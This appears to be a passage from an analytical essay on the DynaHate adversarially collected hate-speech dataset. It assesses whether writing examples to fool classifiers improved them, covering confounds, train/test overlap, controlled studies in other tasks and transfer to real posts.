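The paper shows that its models improved, and that most of the improvement on R4 came from R2. It can't show that writing against a model caused the gains. To test that, the team would have needed some annotators with the same training, pay, time and instructions to write entries without seeing a model's answers. It could then have trained one classifier on each set and compared them. Dinan and colleagues had collected a comparison set of this kind for offensive language a year earlier, but DynaHate has none.

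Without it, several explanations remain possible. Feedback from the model is one, but only about half of R2's entries received any, because the rest are perturbations. The perturbations might have been just as useful if annotators had based them on ordinary posts.

The writers' skill may also explain some of the gains. Trained annotators who spend weeks inventing varied examples under expert supervision may well produce good training data whether or not they are trying to fool a classifier. Kiela and colleagues say that a model in the loop is clearly useful for evaluation, but concede that its value for producing training data is less certain.

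Class balance could also explain some of the gains. Only 22% of R0 is hateful or toxic, compared with half of R2. A classifier trained mostly on harmless text tends to label too little text as hateful, and more balanced data can correct this without any adversarial writing. But balance can't fully explain the gains, because R1 and R3 are also fairly close to balanced, and a model trained on R1 alone did badly.

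Some of the gains may come from the change in definition, an explanation that deserves more attention than it gets. R0 pools 11 datasets whose makers labelled different things, in some cases toxicity in general, so M1 learned from data in which a personal insult could count as a positive example. Under DynaHate's and HateCheck's guidelines, an insult that has nothing to do with a group is not hateful. When M1 flagged "you are a complete joke", it may have been applying R0's labels correctly. Training on any few thousand texts labelled under the new guidelines would have corrected some of these "errors", even if nobody had written the texts to fool a model. Comparing M1 with later models therefore mixes this effect with real gains in robustness.

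Researchers could settle part of the question with the released data. According to the notes from Vidgen and colleagues, the file marks each entry as an original or a perturbation, so researchers could easily train one model on R2's originals and another on the same number of originals and perturbations mixed. They could also vary the share of hateful entries. But they can't isolate the effect of feedback, because every original entry comes from an annotator who could see a model's answers. They also can't directly compare successful attempts with failed ones, because the notes list no field for whether an entry fooled the model, although the first version of the paper describes one.

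### Related texts in the training and test sets

Another problem for people who train on DynaHate now is that its official split often puts an original entry in one set and its perturbation in another. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found this when they used the dataset to train and test ordinary classifiers for *To Jev or Not?*, a comparison of moderation tools published in October.

To fix this, they linked every perturbation to its original through the released IDs, along with texts that differed only in capitals, spacing or character encoding. They then kept each linked group in a single set, giving the test set priority. This removed 14.7% of the training texts and 8.0% of the validation texts. In the two other training datasets they examined, the same procedure removed less than 0.3% of the training texts.

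DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, still reached a macro F1 of 0.803 after training on the 28,070 texts that remained, so a modest model can do well on DynaHate's test set without having seen a test entry's twin. This score is not comparable to M4's 75.97, which is for R4 alone and came from a model with no R4 entries in its training data. DistilBERT's score covers the test sets of all four rounds, including R1, on which models trained on that round scored in the mid-90s in the first version of the paper.

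The overlap could raise or lower scores. Plain duplicates would inflate them, but perturbations have reversed labels. A model that memorises "Muslims are a threat to the UK" as hateful may wrongly flag the version with "not" in the test set, which would lower its score. But the training version also gives the model practice with the same topic, vocabulary and writing style, which could raise its score. Paschalides and colleagues report no score for DistilBERT trained on the uncleaned data, so their results don't show which effect is stronger. Even a direct comparison would need care, because removing texts also shrinks the training set.

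The overlap between twins does not undermine the R4 comparison of M1 to M4, because an original and its perturbation always belong to the same round and none of these models had trained on R4. The overlap could distort the scores of models tested on a round they had also trained on. These include most models that later users train on the full dataset.

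## Whether data written to fool a model helps with real posts

DynaHate's test sets consist entirely of text that annotators wrote for the project. A moderation system processes a large volume of ordinary posts, nearly all of them harmless, and the few hateful ones come mostly from people who aren't thinking about classifiers. Researchers disagree about whether training on adversarial text helps with such posts.

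### Objections and replies

When Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, they listed the main objections to the method and conceded several, including that it risks producing unnatural text. Crowdworkers' writing is already artificial because they aren't communicating with anyone, and looking for model errors can make it more so. Editing real text seems to help. In Dynabench's sentiment task, workers who altered a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than workers who started from scratch, and DynaHate made a similar change in R3.

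Kiela and colleagues also cited *Beat the AI* (2020), in which Max Bartolo and colleagues found that models trained only on adversarial questions did worse on ordinary ones. Training on both kinds maintained or slightly improved scores on ordinary questions, so Kiela and colleagues recommended mixing the two.

Another objection is that the data may depend too heavily on the target model. Annotators can concentrate on one weakness until retraining fixes it, and the new model may forget what an earlier round taught it. Kiela and colleagues suggest testing on the data from every round and using several different models as targets at once, whereas DynaHate used only one per round. They have no way to account for future models. They assume that current models together are good enough that their mistakes fall near the true boundary between labels, but admit that nothing guarantees this.

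Adversarial data also costs more than ordinary data. Writing and checking one example cost about $0.50 in one ordinary language inference dataset and $0.64 in another, but about $1.00 in *Adversarial NLI*. The cost tends to rise with each round because more attempts to fool the models fail as the models improve.

The main argument for using such data is that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in critical systems. Moderation seems to fit, since some people space out letters or use code words to get past a filter. The fit is imperfect because DynaHate's annotators saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, while someone posting hate usually learns only whether the post stayed up. Average performance also matters in moderation. If 1% of a million posts are hateful, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point flags 9,900 more harmless posts,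 almost as many as the 10,000 hateful ones.

### Controlled tests in other tasks

DynaHate has no comparison group, but a study of question answering does. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. Base pay was the same for every group, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

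The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For each passage, they put whichever of the five questions had fooled BERT in the first set, the same number of randomly chosen attempts (successful or not) in the second, and the same number of ordinary questions in the third. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

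| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on the study's ordinary questions | Tested on an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |
| Any attempts | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |
| Successful attempts + existing data | 49.5% | 58.3% | 72.6% |
| Any attempts + existing data | 47.6% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
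| Ordinary questions + existing data | 41.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

Most of the drop in performance on ordinary questions came from keeping only the attempts that fooled the model. Training on attempts whether or not they succeeded helped nearly as much on adversarial questions and hurt performance on ordinary ones much less. This is slightly encouraging for DynaHate, which kept its failed attempts.

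The lower half of the table is relevant to the advice to mix. Adding 23,100 questions from the existing dataset removed almost all the differences on that dataset. But on the study's own ordinary questions, the model trained on successful attempts fell further, from 67.9% to 58.3%. Mixing therefore protected performance on the kind of data that was added, but not on other ordinary text.

Models do better on these tests when their training data resembles them, so results on outside data are more informative. On three older adversarial test sets, RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled a model beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions by 6.2 to 9.3 points. On 12 outside datasets, Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data usually gave worse results, and the pattern was similar when they added the existing data. Kiela, a co-author of the study, led Dynabench, so the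 study included a proponent of adversarial data collection.

A few rounds may not be enough. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a test of this in language inference. Because continuing for years was impractical, the researchers ran many short rounds on a small set of passages. Crowdworkers wrote statements with no model, with a fixed model, or with a model that changed over the rounds. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) cite the study for the benefits of adversarial collection over multiple rounds in *Dynatask*, a paper on later Dynabench software.

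This doesn't contradict the question answering result, because the test statements were about the same passages as the training statements. Adversarial writing may cover a small area more thoroughly than ordinary writing and still transfer poorly to text from other sources. In abuse detection, too, Dinan and colleagues' classifier lost about five points on ordinary Wikipedia comments, and training on GAHD slightly lowered scores on ordinary German posts.

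### The four target models on real posts

The most direct evidence on DynaHate itself comes from *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), which tested all four target models on several test sets. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation. Implicit Hate contains posts that often express hate indirectly. A third set has 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a project on online attacks in Singapore. The table gives macro F1 from 0 to 100, and the Reddit scores are averages over the six years.

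| Test set | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 62.4 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| DynaHate, all rounds | 58.3 | 70.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| HateXplain | 69.9 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Implicit Hate | 61.5 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| Reddit posts | 59.8 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 59.2 |

The score rose by more than 32 points from M1 to M4 on HateCheck, but by less than one point on HateXplain. The 3.4-point gain on Implicit Hate is probably real, though M3 barely improved on M1 there. The score did not rise on the Reddit posts.

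Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that dynamic adversarial training doesn't make models more robust to changes over time. They call the first model "r1" and say the later models were trained on more adversarial examples than it was, but "r1" is M1, which was trained on no adversarial data. The HateCheck scores confirm this, since they closely match the accuracies of M1, M2 and M4 in the original project. The study therefore compares models trained with and without adversarial data, which makes it a better test than they suggest.

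Their conclusion is right if it means the training didn't help on these posts. The evidence that it did harm is weaker. M2 and M3 were clearly worse than M1, but M4 was only 0.6 points behind, a gap that could easily be chance with 3,000 posts. M4 scored higher than M1 in 2017, 2018 and 2022, and lower in the other three years.

The labels may also have favoured M1. An "online attack" could well include personal abuse, which the later models, unlike M1, had learned not to flag. This could hide an improvement in recognising hate. Even so, M4's F1 on the hateful class averaged about 40 on these posts, a poor result for a model that scores 95 on HateCheck.

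Over the six years, most of the 20 models in the study got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute this to changing language, but some of it may reflect a fall in the share of posts that were hateful. When hateful posts become rarer, F1 on them tends to fall even if the classifier is as good as before. The hateful share appears to have fallen from about half in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. This estimate comes from the yearly scores of one model that never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it labelled everything harmless.

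The team also took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a newly coined word of similar meaning. M1 changed its label for 3.5% of the pairs and M4 for 6.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. M1 also had the higher macro F1, 64.5 against 57.4. But only about 6% of the sentences seem to be hateful, judging by the score of a model that gave them all the same label, so the F1 scores depend on roughly twenty sentences.

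Across all 20 models, a model's rank on DynaHate did little to predict its rank on the Reddit posts (the correlation was −0.15, with a 90% interval from −0.50 to 0.24). Rank on HateXplain predicted it no better, with a correlation of −0.25. HateXplain consists of real posts, so the artificial origin of DynaHate's text can't fully explain why DynaHate predicted so poorly.

All four models, including M1, trained on R0, which contains a great deal of ordinary labelled text. These results therefore show the effect of adding adversarial data to ordinary data, the mixture Kiela and colleagues recommend. For M4, the addition did little to harm or improve performance on real posts.

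### DynaHate against ordinary data of the same size

A developer who can use only one dataset has to choose which one. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) compared DynaHate with two conventional English datasets, one of tweets (Founta and colleagues, 2018) and one of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit (Kennedy and colleagues, 2020).

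The researchers took 20,000 entries from each and used them to train XLM-T, a model already trained on tweets in more than 30 languages. They then trained it further on a small number of labelled tweets in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic or Italian. They tested each version on other tweets from the same collection and on the matching part of *Multilingual HateCheck*, repeating each experiment with ten random samples. The table shows each version's macro F1 score, averaged over the five languages.

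| First training step | Tweets, after 20 examples | Tweets, after 200 | Tweets, after 2,000 | HateCheck, after 20 | HateCheck, after 200 | HateCheck, after 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 65 | 72 | 27 | 38 | 45 |
| DynaHate | 59 | 68 | 72 | 71 | 68 | 59 |
| Founta | 61 | 67 | 72 | 51 | 49 | 46 |
| Kennedy | 60 | 67 | 71 | 49 | 46 | 46 |

On real tweets, the three English datasets were about equally useful. With only 20 examples in the new language, Founta had a small lead on average, and DynaHate was best only in Spanish. With 2,000 examples, English data made little difference, whichever dataset it came from. Founta may have had a slight advantage because it consists of tweets, like the test data.

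On HateCheck, the model trained on DynaHate was about 20 points ahead after 20 examples. Its score then fell as it was trained on more tweets, mainly because of Hindi and Arabic. Röttger and colleagues point out that the tweet collections in those languages cover narrow topics, and that models trained on more of them came closer to labelling everything harmless.

This experiment controls for the amount of data, and the Kennedy sample was half hateful, close to DynaHate's balance, so size and balance alone don't explain DynaHate's large lead on HateCheck. The experiment can't show that trying to fool a model caused the lead, because the DynaHate sample also included perturbations and entries written to fit the pivots. It shows that 20,000 invented entries can be about as useful for classifying real tweets as 20,000 real posts, at least as a first step towards a classifier in another language.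 This is a better result for DynaHate than the comparison of M1 with M4, where its entries were added to a much larger collection.

### The released classifier in 2026

Researchers still use the classifier released with DynaHate for comparison and as a starting point for new ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did both in *PersonaHate* (November 2026). They had eight language models imitate various personas and write texts about 34 identity groups, then trained detectors on about 67,000 of these texts. The table shows F1 on the hateful class before and after they trained the released classifier on the texts. It also includes Cardiff-RoBERTa, a similar classifier trained on 13 English hate speech datasets.

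| | HateBenchSet (written by language models) | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released classifier | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 |
| With PersonaHate training | 87.8 | 69.2 | 81.3 | 70.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 |

The 82.3 on Davidson, a set of tweets, isn't an independent result, because R0 includes that dataset. On the other two sets of real posts, the released classifier is close to Cardiff-RoBERTa, slightly better on HateXplain and slightly worse on Measuring Hate Speech (comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit). Zhang and colleagues removed posts labelled "offensive" from HateXplain and Davidson, which made the task easier because offensive posts that fall short of hate are among the hardest to classify.

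The extra training showed the same pattern as DynaHate, with a different kind of invented text. It raised the average over the four benchmarks by 2.1 points, but the whole gain came from the benchmark that language models wrote. The average over the three sets of real posts stayed at 73.8.

The released classifier, whose training data ended by early 2021, reached an F1 of 63.2 on a benchmark of newer topics such as masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.5. Most of the classifier's advantage over Claude and Gemini came from posts about masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot, where the target is often not a protected group. The commercial models may have been applying a narrower definition of hate than the one behind the benchmark's labels. On anti-Asian hate, which any usual definition covers, Claude and Gemini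 both scored higher than the classifier's 75.0.

### Current language models

The strongest general models now beat the classifiers trained on DynaHate at DynaHate's own task. In October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the dataset's definition of hate and no training examples, and it scored a macro F1 of 89.7 on the test sets of all four rounds. M4 scored 81.0 on them in *Hatevolution*. GPT-4o scored only 57.3 there, but it had to judge whether a text was "respectful" or "toxic", and many of DynaHate's harmless entries would count as toxic because they contain swearing or personal abuse. GPT-6 Sol may have seen some of DynaHate in training, since the dataset has been public for years.

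Paschalides and colleagues also tested how well small classifiers transfer between datasets. DistilBERT scored 84.5 on HateCheck when trained on DynaHate, but only 33.4 when trained on HateXplain and 27.3 when trained on Measuring Hate Speech. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 24. So a small model learns things from DynaHate that it does not learn from those collections of real posts. But they found favourable transfer only from DynaHate to HateCheck, not from DynaHate to real comments, and they note that DynaHate and HateCheck both consist of text written to probe classifiers.

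GPT-6 Sol still does worse on real posts than on adversarial ones. It scored 77.6 on HateXplain and 68.2 on Measuring Hate Speech, even when given a definition for each dataset. Unclear or inconsistent labels may explain part of this. DistilBERT, a far smaller model, scored between 80 and 82 on each dataset after training on that dataset's posts. A platform with plenty of posts labelled under its own rules may therefore gain more from training on them than from using DynaHate or a much larger model.
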